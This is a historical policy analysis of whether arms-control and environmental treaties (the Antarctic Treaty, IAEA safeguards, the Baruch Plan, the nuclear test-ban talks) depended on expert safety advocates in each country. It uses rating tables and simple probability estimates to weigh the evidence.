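| Argentina | Research that also supported the national claim | 1 | Protection for the claim; the nuclear ban; fear of Soviet bases |
| Chile | The same, with a smaller programme | 1 | Protection for the claim; fear of exclusion |

American scientists briefed the National Security Council and the board that coordinated its policies. In Britain, Brian Roberts, a polar researcher who worked for the Foreign Office, helped to shape the plan for an international regime and attended the conference. But Roberts mostly wanted to end a territorial dispute, which is hard to count as warning about a technology. Support for international control was an argument for restraint only on a generous reading, in that it meant giving up the race for territory.

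Chile was especially open about the connection between science and territory. Its government put General Ramón Cañas, a geopolitical theorist, in charge of its IGY programme. He later complained that Chile lost rights in each new agreement: "There is a war for dominion and the weapon is science." The Argentine Antarctic Institute had twelve permanent scientists, most of whom probably cared more about geology and meteorology than about sovereignty, but all of Argentina's IGY research in Antarctica took place inside the sector it claimed.

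### What the scientists' presence is worth as evidence

The United States invited only countries that had done Antarctic research during the IGY, so every signatory was certain to have specialists, whether or not they influenced anyone. Finding scientists in all twelve countries therefore doesn't help show whether they caused the treaty or governments would have made it anyway. It would also be circular to treat the treaty itself as proof that they had influence.

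Evidence about particular decisions is more informative. For example, a cabinet paper might show that a minister accepted inspection because scientists had asked for it. If such a paper were four times as likely to exist if scientists had caused the treaty, finding it would move the odds that they did from even to four to one. The closest example in the record is the delay in the American claim. It suggests that a scientific programme can hold back a harmful step, but the officials who wanted the delay had other reasons for it.

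Argentina is a better test of whether a government needs expert advocates at home. It was reluctant, it accepted terms that were damaging in domestic politics, and its rating when it signed seems to have been 1. Howkins worked in the foreign ministry archives in Buenos Aires and Santiago, so historians are less likely to have overlooked local scientists than in the ozone case. The evidence for the Soviet rating is weaker because he relied mainly on Western documents for what Moscow wanted. A Soviet polar scientist could have urged the leadership to keep weapons out of Antarctica without leaving any trace in those documents.

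## Do experts always favour restraint? Early nuclear safeguards

Most scientists in Antarctica wanted to keep working there and had little to say about weapons. Nuclear scientists could not avoid the subject, because the reactors they were building also made material for bombs. Even so, some of the most influential of them argued against the inspections that diplomats were trying to introduce.

The safeguards system that governments built between 1956 and 1971 is a good test of whether specialists who understand a danger will press for limits on it. India's leading nuclear physicist opposed inspection as unfair. The Soviet Union resisted it for years and then became one of its strongest supporters. West German engineers disliked intrusive inspection and worked out a lighter form, and other governments adopted much of it.

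### How inspectors account for nuclear material

In a reactor, some of the uranium fuel turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant can dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or a bomb. Safeguards make it more likely that somebody will notice if a government is making a bomb, but they cannot stop it from doing so.

Inspectors check a plant's records against their own measurements and calculate how much material is missing:

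**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Here is a year's account for an invented reprocessing plant.

| | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10 |
| Received in spent fuel | 1,000 |
| Shipped out | 995 |
| Closing stock | 12 |
| Unaccounted for | 3 |

The missing 3 kilograms may not be missing, because nobody can measure plutonium exactly when it is dissolved in acid or stuck to the inside of pipes. Suppose the measurement errors together have a standard deviation of 3 kilograms, or 0.3 percent of the plutonium that enters the plant. Inspectors who will accept a false alarm in one year out of twenty should then investigate any gap above about 4.9 kilograms (1.64 × 3). But a real loss of 4.9 kilograms would trigger the alarm only half the time, since the errors are as likely to make the loss look smaller as larger. A loss would have to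 reach about 9.9 kilograms to have a 95 percent chance of triggering the alarm, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

With the same percentage error, inspectors at a plant a tenth as large could reliably detect a loss of about 1 kilogram. Accounting therefore works much better for a research laboratory than for a large factory. Taking stock more often also helps, but the plant may have to stop work while inspectors do it.

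The Agency first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1967, at West Valley in New York State. Fischer reports in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that ten inspectors took part, that the plant processed ten tons of spent fuel, and that less than 0.3 percent of the material went unaccounted for. In the mid-1950s, nobody had known whether such close accounting was possible. American officials considered "spiking" nuclear material with something highly radioactive to make it easier to track, but this proved impractical. One task force estimated that a single medium-sized chemical plant would need forty full-time inspectors. According to the National Security Archive's *Report for Atomic Energy Commission*, the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired early technical talks on the problem, recommended working out how much diverted material would be dangerous.

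### From the Statute to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would receive nuclear material from the great powers and supply it for peaceful use. His officials soon saw that spreading nuclear technology conflicted with controlling it. They went ahead anyway, partly because they expected other countries to sell reactors with fewer conditions if the United States held back.

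Twelve governments, including India and the Soviet Union, drafted a Statute in Washington in early 1956, and 81 approved it that October. It gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but only for projects that the Agency had helped or that governments asked it to inspect. At the final conference, Thailand proposed letting a state invite inspectors into any of its nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government asking to be inspected. A committee saw no need for rules on recovering the cost of such inspections. Thailand's clause later became one of the legal foundations of inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

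| Date | Step | What the Agency could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Statute | Projects it helped, and anything governments asked it to inspect, but with no agreed procedures |
| 1961 | First safeguards system | Reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat |
| 1964–1965 | Extension, then a new and simpler system | Reactors of any size; reprocessing plants from 1966 and fuel factories from 1968 |
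| 1971 | Model agreement for the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty | All nuclear material in peaceful use in countries without nuclear weapons |

The first system was weak even for small reactors. The version that the Board of Governors provisionally approved in April 1960 exempted reactors of less than 3 megawatts, up to a total of 6 megawatts in each country, though the United States had wanted at least nominal safeguards on all of them. The vote was 16 to 0, with India, Ceylon and three Soviet bloc members abstaining and two other members not taking part, according to the U.S. State Department's *Background on IAEA Safeguards Document* (1960). Rules adopted in 1961 required the Agency to give at least a week's notice of a routine inspection and to name the inspectors, whom the host government could reject.

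The Agency did not make its first inspection until 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the Agency, attributes the slow start partly to negotiators struggling to explain how inspection would work. Developing countries also suspected that the great powers wanted to limit their access to nuclear technology.

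### India's case against inspection

Homi Bhabha turned that suspicion into a detailed argument. He had studied physics at Cambridge, returned to India in 1939 and founded a research institute in Bombay with money from a trust set up by his uncle. Sarkar (2022), in *Ploughshares and Swords*, describes the leaders of India's nuclear programme as a small elite who had access to political power and strongly wanted "freedom of action". They bought technology from several countries and kept both civilian and military uses open. The programme's base in Bombay, almost 900 miles from the capital, also helped protect it from parliamentary oversight.

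Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru did not reject inspection in principle. In his reply to Eisenhower's proposal, published by the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, he said that India would give up some independence alongside other countries, as long as no small group of them dominated the system. But he could not see why Eisenhower wanted to control ordinary uranium as well as the material that goes into bombs.

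At the 1956 conference, Bhabha objected to a clause that let the Agency demand custody of a country's surplus plutonium, because it would give "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the members of the Agency's Board, power over any country that accepted help. He also opposed safeguards on natural uranium and on later generations of material. Safeguards on later generations would let inspectors follow plutonium made from Agency-supplied fuel into the next reactor, and then follow whatever that reactor produced, so a country that began its programme with the Agency's help might never be free of inspection.

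In a 1960 note held by the National Security Archive, the Indian government objected that only countries that asked for help would be inspected, while those that already had an advanced nuclear industry would be left alone. It said newly independent countries had good reason to fear foreign control of their electricity supply. It also said that reactors and uranium were becoming ordinary traded goods, and that a country with the skill and determination to build a bomb would not be put off by the cost of making its own material. India was willing to consider any system that applied to everyone.

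The complaint about inequality was strong, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were still making bombs and the proposed system did not require them to accept inspection. In 1962 the United States invited the Agency to inspect four American reactors to help test the procedures, but it could choose the reactors.

The argument about natural uranium was much weaker, because a reactor that runs on it makes plutonium very well. India planned to use natural uranium in CIRUS, a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. The National Security Archive (2019) says that the reactor's weak safeguards made it easier for India to produce plutonium. India used plutonium from CIRUS in its first nuclear explosion, on 18 May 1974, and described the test as peaceful. Two Agency inspectors were in the country that day. *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*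 (Reyes, 2024) recounts that one of them, Dimitri Perricos, learned of the test from the newspapers.

Bhabha had died eight years earlier, and it is uncertain whether he had wanted a bomb all along. According to The Wire's *Homi Bhabha, Jawaharlal Nehru and the Bomb*, B. K. Nehru, a cousin of Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru, recalled asking Bhabha in 1951 why he was not planning one. Bhabha replied, "The old man won't let me." If the recollection is right, the prime minister was restraining his scientist.

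India rates a 1 for the 1956 Statute, with organised expert opposition, but it signed anyway. The Statute required little of India, which could avoid inspection by not asking for help, and membership brought a nearly permanent seat on the Board under a formula India's own delegation had devised. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have opened its whole programme to inspectors. This is roughly what we would expect if every side needs its own experts, but China's first nuclear test in 1964 had also given India a strong military reason to refuse.

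### What suppliers could demand

India still accepted some inspection. In February 1963 the Board agreed to extend safeguards to larger reactors. India did not object, perhaps because it was buying such reactors from Canada and the United States, which wanted them inspected.

When a supplier provides a reactor only if the recipient accepts inspection, the reactor works like a side payment in the model of joining. The supplier loses this leverage if another country offers the same reactor without inspection.

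Japan was the most willing buyer. In 1958 it proposed that the Agency take over the checks required by Japan's agreement with the United States, and the following year the Agency agreed to safeguard a Japanese research reactor and its Canadian uranium. Fischer writes that when the United States began to require Agency inspection in new and amended supply agreements, every partner except Japan objected strenuously. Most accepted inspection but preferred the American inspectors they already knew and got on with to strangers who might come from a hostile country. But they still depended on the United States for fuel, and many of their agreements were due for amendment.

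By June 1964, the Agency had safeguards agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. Six years later it had agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors and four other plants. Specialists in so many countries are unlikely to have all become convinced of the need for inspection in that time. According to an RJISSF roundtable on her book, Roehrlich's main argument is that the Agency's promotion of nuclear energy helped it succeed. That makes sense if the reactors gave governments a reason to accept the inspectors.

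The suppliers needed one another's cooperation. In 1959 Britain told the Americans that it could not promise to keep its safeguards policy unless all the leading suppliers, including the Soviet Union, stopped large exports without safeguards. France helped Israel build a reactor at Dimona, and South Africa sold Israel ten tonnes of uranium oxide under a promise of peaceful use but without inspection.

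Expert advocates mattered in the supplying countries. The United States was at 3 because Rabi helped to plan the controls, and the Atomic Energy Commission, under the chemist Glenn Seaborg, pressed for mandatory inspection in the Non-Proliferation Treaty when the State Department's first draft made it optional. American experts could therefore influence what other countries did without persuading anyone there. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews proposals to control AI chips in a similar way and notes the objection that a club of suppliers would deepen inequality between countries.

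### Why the Soviet Union changed its mind

The Soviet Union was a supplier too, but at first it sided with India. It joined the talks on the Agency because it wanted political influence and scientific contacts, and did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear energy. Before and during the 1956 conference, Moscow radio broadcast appeals to weaken parts of the Statute that the Soviet Union finally accepted, according to the National Security Archive's *Observations on the IAEA Conference* (1956). In 1958 Soviet delegates backed an Indian proposal not to set up a safeguards division, but it lost by 17 votes to 6.

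Soviet officials understood the danger. In 1954 they told the Americans that spreading peaceful reactors could speed up the arms race, because the reactors would make material for bombs. Not every Soviet specialist opposed inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* records that the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn urged his government in 1946 to stop appearing to oppose the whole idea.

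In the autumn of 1959 Vasily Emelyanov, a metallurgist and senior nuclear official, discussed safeguards in New York with Rabi and the British physicist John Cockcroft. Cockcroft's notes, held by the National Security Archive, show that Emelyanov accepted inspection in principle but thought it necessary only where a plant separated plutonium or enriched uranium. He said a power reactor in a country without a separation plant did not need inspection, because the plutonium was still in the spent fuel. He also criticised a draft Agency rule based on the critical size of nuclear material, because the staff applying it would have no access to the secret data.

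These were reasonable technical points, and they suggest that Soviet and Western specialists could have agreed on a system. But Emelyanov stressed that he was speaking only for himself, and Cockcroft thought he had no power to act. The British Foreign Office suspected that Moscow had approved the conversation to find out what the West wanted. Soviet policy did not change for more than three years.

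In June 1963 Emelyanov told a startled Board that the Soviet Union had always regarded safeguards as the Agency's most important task. Fischer believes that Soviet leaders were mainly worried about West Germany and its growing nuclear programme, and there is good evidence that they were. *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999) reports that in 1966 Igor Morokhov, who led the Soviet delegation to the Agency, told Seaborg that West Germany was his government's chief concern. But Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet negotiator, also read and commented on Fischer's manuscript, so the two histories are not fully independent.

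Fear of West Germany alone does not explain the timing. The Soviet government had warned in July 1956 that Euratom, the nuclear organisation that six Western European countries were planning, would help West Germany to get the bomb. Yet it opposed the Agency's inspectors for another seven years. Fischer attributes this to a 1958 American agreement with Euratom that let the Europeans inspect themselves. Since the Agency's inspectors would not be going to West Germany, the Soviet Union had little to gain from strengthening them. But in 1963 it was still far from certain that they would ever go there.

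By then, the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both superpowers into looking for agreements, and the Soviet Union had quarrelled with China after helping it to build a bomb. Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that a prototype bomb had been packed for China before he cancelled the shipment. His memoirs are not always reliable, but Soviet leaders had certainly learned that a country they helped could become a nuclear rival.

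Military and political fears therefore explain the change better than advice from specialists. Emelyanov may have helped by showing that inspection could work without being very intrusive, but there is no record that he urged the leadership to accept it. The Soviet Union rates 1 for 1956. It might rate 3 by 1963 if Emelyanov, who was senior enough to be heard, was arguing for inspection in private, but 1 is still the safer rating.

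The change also placed very little burden on the Soviet Union, and a government needs little persuading to support inspection of other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require the Soviet Union to accept inspection at home, and in 1966 Seaborg expected it to insist on this exemption.

### The engineers at Karlsruhe

West Germany had much more to lose. It had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and it hoped to become a major exporter of reactors. Its companies feared that foreign inspectors would steal their designs. Other Euratom members had similar worries. Francis Perrin, the head of France's nuclear agency, complained to Seaborg in 1964 that an inspector might come from "any country, like Russia".

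In February 1967 a West German official set out the government's aims for the treaty talks. The government would try to avoid an article on safeguards. If it couldn't, it wanted less inspection by people and more automatic instruments at key points in the production process. It also wanted the same rules to apply to the nuclear powers' civilian industries, and Euratom to keep a role.

The talks on this article took most of 1967. During the dispute, Timerbaev writes, the United States said it had stopped a fuel shipment to West German power stations. In a small railway carriage above Lake Geneva, Timerbaev and the American lawyer George Bunn discussed letting countries make their safeguards agreements with the Agency either individually or together with other states. This would let Euratom negotiate as a group while the Agency kept the right to check its members. When the delegations had a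 full draft of the article, the Soviet delegation sent it to Moscow as the American "Foster plan" and the Americans sent it to Washington as the Soviet "Roschin plan", which caused some confusion when the two governments discussed it.

The compromise settled who would inspect, and engineers led by Wolf Häfele and Karl Wirtz at the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe worked on what the inspectors would do. They treated a country's nuclear industry as a flow of material. If inspectors can measure all the material that enters and leaves a section of a factory, they can calculate how much is missing without seeing the machinery inside. A company can then keep its process secret, and instruments at the points of measurement, called "strategic points", can do some of the inspectors' work. Fischer says many of the ideas in the treaty's preamble and the 1971 model agreement were attributed to Häfele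 and Wirtz.

Forty-eight countries took part in drafting the model agreement. West Germany and its Euratom partners won two limits. Safeguards would apply to nuclear material but not to equipment, and routine inspections would take place only at strategic points agreed in advance. In return, the United States and the Soviet Union insisted that inspectors make their own measurements instead of merely checking the national authorities' work. The Agency could also ask for a special inspection if it thought the routine ones were not enough.

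The new agreement went much deeper than the old one in that it covered a country's entire stock of peaceful nuclear material, not just particular reactors or shipments. The Karlsruhe engineers helped to make it acceptable to the industries that had most to hide. But inspectors who stay at agreed points in declared plants will not usually find an undeclared one. In 1991 the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme raised doubts about the whole system, and governments moved to strengthen it. The limits on access were among the concessions needed to reach agreement, though Karlsruhe was not solely responsible for the system's weaknesses, since Japan and others had also wanted narrow inspection.

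West Germany is hard to rate. In 1957 eighteen of its leading nuclear scientists, including Wirtz, publicly opposed nuclear weapons for the country's armed forces and said they would not help to make them. That was a clear argument for restraint, but ten years later Wirtz's centre was looking for ways to limit inspection. A scientist can consistently oppose nuclear weapons and want limited inspection, especially one who is confident that the local industry is peaceful, though the Soviet government had no reason to share that confidence.

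| Government | What its leading specialists wanted | Rating | Organised expert opposition to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, at the 1956 Statute | Nuclear technology without outside control | 1 | Strong |
| Soviet Union, at the 1956 Statute | Nuclear cooperation; some accepted narrow inspection | 1 | Unclear, since public opposition followed government policy |
| West Germany, signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 | A civilian industry with light inspection | 1 on inspection; 2 or 3 on nuclear weapons | Strong at first, then a source of new proposals |

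### Expertise and interest

All three countries had plenty of people who understood how a civilian reactor could lead to a bomb. Understanding this did not lead them to press for controls, probably because most of them had spent their careers trying to build reactors. Bhabha needed imported technology and did not want conditions attached to it. The Karlsruhe engineers worked in an industry that hoped to sell its designs abroad. Yuri Ovchinnikov had a similar incentive when he promoted biological weapons to get money for Soviet biology, although neither Bhabha nor the Germans did anything comparable. A diplomat who wants to know whether a rival has an expert safety constituency should therefore ask who pays its specialists and what they hope to build.

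Specialists who oppose an agreement may still be useful to its negotiators, because they know which rules would fail and which would be needlessly expensive. But their criticism seems to be better partly when they expect the rules to apply to them. Indian and Soviet delegates tried to stop or delay the 1961 system, and the long quarrel produced a document that one critic called "one of the most convoluted pieces of verbal expression in history". After the Soviet Union changed sides, a working group replaced it within a year. The Karlsruhe engineers began their work when some form of inspection already looked likely, so they had a good reason to find one that they could accept in their factories.

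## What failed negotiations show, and how much a few cases can prove

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs if an international authority took control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere. That plan failed, and in 1956 governments settled for far more limited nuclear inspections.

Unlike signed treaties, talks that fail even though both governments have expert advocates show that such advocates are not sufficient for an agreement.

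### The Baruch Plan

Scientists began to argue for international control of atomic weapons before anyone had tested one. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb project and start negotiating. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mostly wondered whether Bohr was a security risk.

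American scientists got a better hearing early in 1946, when the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the State Department. The report was named after the two men who oversaw the work. The U.S. Department of Energy's *International Control* explains that an international body of scientists and administrators would run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry itself, rather than rely mainly on inspectors. It would own the world's uranium and spread its plants among several countries, so that no government could seize them all if the scheme collapsed. Countries could still run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the planners believed would be hard to turn into a bomb. Other scientists soon objected that denaturing was impractical.

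The plan that Los Alamos National Laboratory describes depended on American and Soviet cooperation. President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present it to the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch made the terms harsher. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no right of veto, and a survey of Soviet uranium as the first step, while the Americans kept their bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secret research and its secret uranium deposits, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

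The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order, requiring governments to destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and it kept the veto. Each side was asking the other to give up its main advantage first. In December a United Nations commission approved the American terms by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and a Soviet veto in the Security Council would have blocked anything further.

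### What Soviet physicists could say

Soviet physicists had much less room to argue. On 12 October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, appealed to two of Stalin's closest colleagues for a less negative line on inspection. Just over two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary", and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. The Wilson Center history suggests that these events were connected. But Skobeltsyn was advising his government on how to negotiate, not warning it about the bomb.

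Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the Soviet Union's best-known physicists, left the bomb project in December 1945. His letters to Stalin complained about how the project was managed and about Lavrentiy Beria, the former secret police chief who ran it, but did not argue for restraint. He lost his institute the following year. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Kapitsa was the only Soviet atomic scientist who could refuse to build the bomb without dire consequences, and even he spent seven years under house arrest. His colleagues may also have known little about the argument for restraint abroad. When a Soviet physics journal later printed *The letter of Niels Bohr to President Roosevelt of the USA (1944)*, it noted that few Soviet physicists had known of the letter until recently.

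The Soviet Union therefore rates 1 for 1946, or 3 on a generous reading of Skobeltsyn's letter. The United States rates 3, although its scientists were losing access by the time Baruch spoke. Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policy.

### Why the talks failed

In 1946, a strong expert constituency on one side was not enough to secure an agreement. The failure is consistent with the idea that every side needs its own experts, but it fits the bargaining view just as well. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to give it up. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have exposed Soviet military secrets.

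Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, compare the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In their account, the balance of power changed the outcome. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other.

Bolder Soviet physicists would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe list some circumstances that might have, including Stalin's early death and military parity between the United States and the Soviet Union, but they don't list advice from Soviet scientists. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet counterproposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

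### The Geneva Conference of Experts

By 1958 both superpowers had influential scientists who wanted to stop nuclear tests. President Eisenhower's science advisers told him that a lasting halt would preserve an American technical lead, so danger was not their only argument. The prominent weapons physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence opposed a ban. The United States rates 3, with organised expert opposition.

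On the Soviet side, Igor Kurchatov and several colleagues wrote in 1954 that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life on earth impossible. PBS describes the Soviet test of 1955 as a turning point, after which Kurchatov and Andrei Sakharov argued against further testing. In a recollection published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), Sakharov says he took Kurchatov a list of ways to manage without tests in September 1958, such as replacing some with computer calculations. He thought Kurchatov was "the only person who had any chance of influencing Khrushchev". Khrushchev rejected the appeal, but Kurchatov had access to him, so the Soviet Union probably rates 3 as well.

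Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on how to detect secret tests before diplomats discussed a treaty. Khrushchev objected that technical experts could not solve political problems, then gave way. From 1 July to 21 August 1958, specialists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva. They agreed to look for sound waves, radioactive debris, radio signals and seismic waves.

Underground tests were the hardest to detect, because their seismic waves resemble those of small earthquakes. The experts had data from only one such test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tonnes of TNT). The Western side first wanted about 650 stations to monitor explosions as small as 1 kiloton, and the Soviet side wanted 100. They compromised on a system for explosions of 5 kilotons and above, with 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships. Even this system would leave 20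 to 100 events a year that might be tests, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for American intelligence officers, Scoville lists three concessions by the Soviet delegation: sampling flights with foreign observers on board, 15 to 20 stations on Soviet territory, and the principle of inspection. Before the conference, many American delegates had suspected that Moscow wanted a system it could evade, and Scoville says the talks changed their minds.

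### How the agreement came apart

Diplomats began negotiating a treaty that October. By February 1959 they were deadlocked over who should staff the stations. According to the news report *Deadlock at Geneva*, Soviet delegates asked how they could trust international staff not to cover up Western cheating or falsely accuse the Soviet Union.

Meanwhile the United States had carried out more underground tests, and its seismologists concluded that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought. Specialists met again in November and December 1959 to discuss the new data. Barth shows how much they disagreed in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. In both formulas below, *Y* is the explosion's size in kilotons and *M* is its seismic magnitude.

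| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton test | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Magnitude of a 20-kiloton test | 4.95 | 5.07 |
| Earthquakes each year larger than a 1-kiloton test | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The American and Soviet formulas gave nearly the same results for large explosions. For small ones, the American formula left inspectors with eight times as many earthquakes to rule out as the Soviet one did. Much of the gap arose because the Soviet side left out readings it considered unreliable, a choice that an American statistician attacked.

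By the end, every scientist's position matched his nationality. This is good evidence for Ronald Krebs's suspicion that experts may reflect their country's interests. But the scientists were not simply following orders. Hans Bethe, who wanted a test ban, defended an American theory that a large cavity could muffle an explosion by a factor of 300, even though the theory made a ban harder to get. Barth also found no sign in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

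In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. In *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, the Soviet weapons physicist Viktor Adamskii recalls his colleagues' worries about testing. Sakharov later said that he had passed Adamskii's suggestion of a partial ban to a minister in 1962. Eisenhower had proposed something similar in 1959, so Soviet scientists may have helped to revive the idea but did not originate it.

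Expert advocates in both capitals were therefore not enough to secure a complete ban. They may still have helped secure the partial one, because the Geneva experts had shown which tests governments could detect from a distance and which would require stations and inspectors on foreign soil. The final treaty did not cover the tests that had caused the dispute.

### The ratings together

The table uses the rating at signature, or during the talks if they failed. An asterisk marks organised expert opposition. Depth is a rough judgement of how much the terms required each country to change.

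| Country | Agreement | Rating | Signature | Depth | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Baruch Plan, 1946 | 3 | No agreement | Very deep | – |
| | Nuclear agency Statute, 1956 | 3 | Signed | Shallow | Kept |
| | Complete test ban, 1958–63 | 3* | No agreement | Deep | – |
| | Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | 1 or 3 | Signed | Moderate | Kept |
| | Partial test ban, 1963 | 3* | Signed | Moderate | Mostly kept |
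| | Biological weapons, 1972 | 3 | Signed | Shallow | Kept |
| | ABM Treaty, 1972 | 3* | Signed | Fairly shallow | Withdrew in 2002 |
| | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 3 | Signed | Moderate, later deep | Kept |
| | Biological inspections, 2001 | 2* | Refused | Moderate | – |
| Soviet Union | Baruch Plan, 1946 | 1 or 3 | Refused | Very deep | – |
| | Nuclear agency Statute, 1956 | 1 | Signed | Shallow | Kept |
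| | Complete test ban, 1958–63 | 3 | No agreement | Deep | – |
| | Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | 1 | Signed | Moderate | Kept |
| | Partial test ban, 1963 | 3 | Signed | Moderate | Mostly kept |
| | Biological weapons, 1972 | 1* | Signed | Deep | Broken in secret |
| | ABM Treaty, 1972 | 3, possibly 2 | Signed | Fairly shallow | One illegal radar |
| | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1 | Signed | Shallow, later deep | Russia missed a deadline |
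| Britain | Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | 1 or 3 | Signed | Moderate | Kept |
| | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2* | Signed | Shallow, later deep | Kept |
| France | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1 | Signed | Shallow, later deep | Kept |
| Japan | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1 | Signed | Moderate, later deep | Kept |
| India | Nuclear agency Statute, 1956 | 1* | Signed | Shallow | Kept |
| | Montreal Protocol, joined 1992 | 1, less certain | Joined | Deep | Kept |
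| China | Montreal Protocol, joined 1991 | 1, possibly higher | Joined | Deep | Some firms cheated |
| | Complete test ban, 1996 | 1 or 3 | Signed, not ratified | Fairly deep | No confirmed test since |
| Argentina | Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | 1 | Signed | Moderate | Kept |
| Chile | Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | 1 | Signed | Moderate | Kept |
| West Germany | Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed 1969 | 1* on inspection | Signed | Deep | Kept |
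| States without germ weapons | Biological weapons, from 1972 | Often 0 | Signed | Very shallow | Little to break |

The Soviet rows are the most useful comparison because the country is the same in each. In the rows rated 1, the Soviet government signed and kept the Antarctic Treaty and the nuclear agency's Statute, but it signed and broke the ban on biological weapons. In the row rated 3, it failed to agree on a complete nuclear test ban. The Antarctic Treaty allowed inspection and the Statute required little, so neither was a hard test of whether a government without advocates keeps its agreements.

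### From one counterexample to a probability

If even one country clearly signed without expert safety advocates, such advocates are not strictly necessary. Excluding the states without germ weapons, nine signatures in the table have a fairly firm rating of 1. India's in 1956 is the clearest because Homi Bhabha argued openly against inspection, so we don't have to infer his views. But the Statute required little of India. Argentina is a better counterexample for deeper agreements, since its government accepted Antarctic terms that hurt it at home.

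The weaker claim is that governments seldom sign without such advocates. Suppose that a share *q* of all agreements have at least one signatory without them. The chance that *n* agreements picked at random all have advocates on every side is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest share that such a perfect record cannot rule out with 95 percent confidence:

**q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Agreements, all with advocates on every side | Upper bound on the share without them |
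|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even if four agreements all had expert safety advocates on every side, half of all agreements could still lack them on at least one side. A researcher would need about 59 such cases, with no exceptions, to show that at most one agreement in twenty has a side without them.

In the actual record, ozone protection, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Antarctic Treaty and the nuclear agency's Statute each had at least one signatory rated 1. If only one agreement in ten had such a signatory, four agreements picked at random would all have one just once in 10,000 tries. But the more signatories a treaty has, the more likely it is to include an exception. If each government has an 80 percent chance of having advocates, independently of the others, all twelve signatories of a treaty will have them only 7 percent of the time, while both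 parties to a two-sided treaty will have them 64 percent of the time. The weaker claim could therefore be roughly right about pairs of rivals but badly wrong about large treaties.

### Why even these numbers are too confident

These agreements are not a random sample. Experts are probably present more often in famous cases than in agreements generally, because a treaty that bureaucrats arranged without scientists may never have a book written about it.

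Countries also influence one another. Britain and France negotiated over ozone as part of one bloc, so their signatures provide less evidence than two independent ones would. Ten signatures from two blocs of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each bloc, provide about as much evidence as 3.3 independent signatures. This raises the upper bound from 26 to about 59 percent. The Soviet Union accounts for four of the nine firm ratings of 1, and the same gaps in the archives could have distorted all four.

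Closed states can hide their advocates too. Someone who read only the transcripts of the 1959 talks would have seen Soviet scientists defending their government's position and might have rated the country 1. Kurchatov's private appeal to Khrushchev is known largely from Sakharov's recollections. If each of the five non-Soviet ratings independently had an even chance of being wrong, the chance that all five were wrong would be about 3 percent. This makes it very hard to defend the claim that agreements strictly need expert safety constituencies on every side, but it doesn't make the individual ratings reliable.

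A condition can also be so common that finding it proves little. Suppose that expert advocates were active on every side in 90 percent of successful negotiations and 85 percent of failed ones. Learning that a negotiation had them would raise a 50 percent chance of success only to about 51 percent. This matters because the test ban talks had advocates on both sides for years without producing a complete ban.

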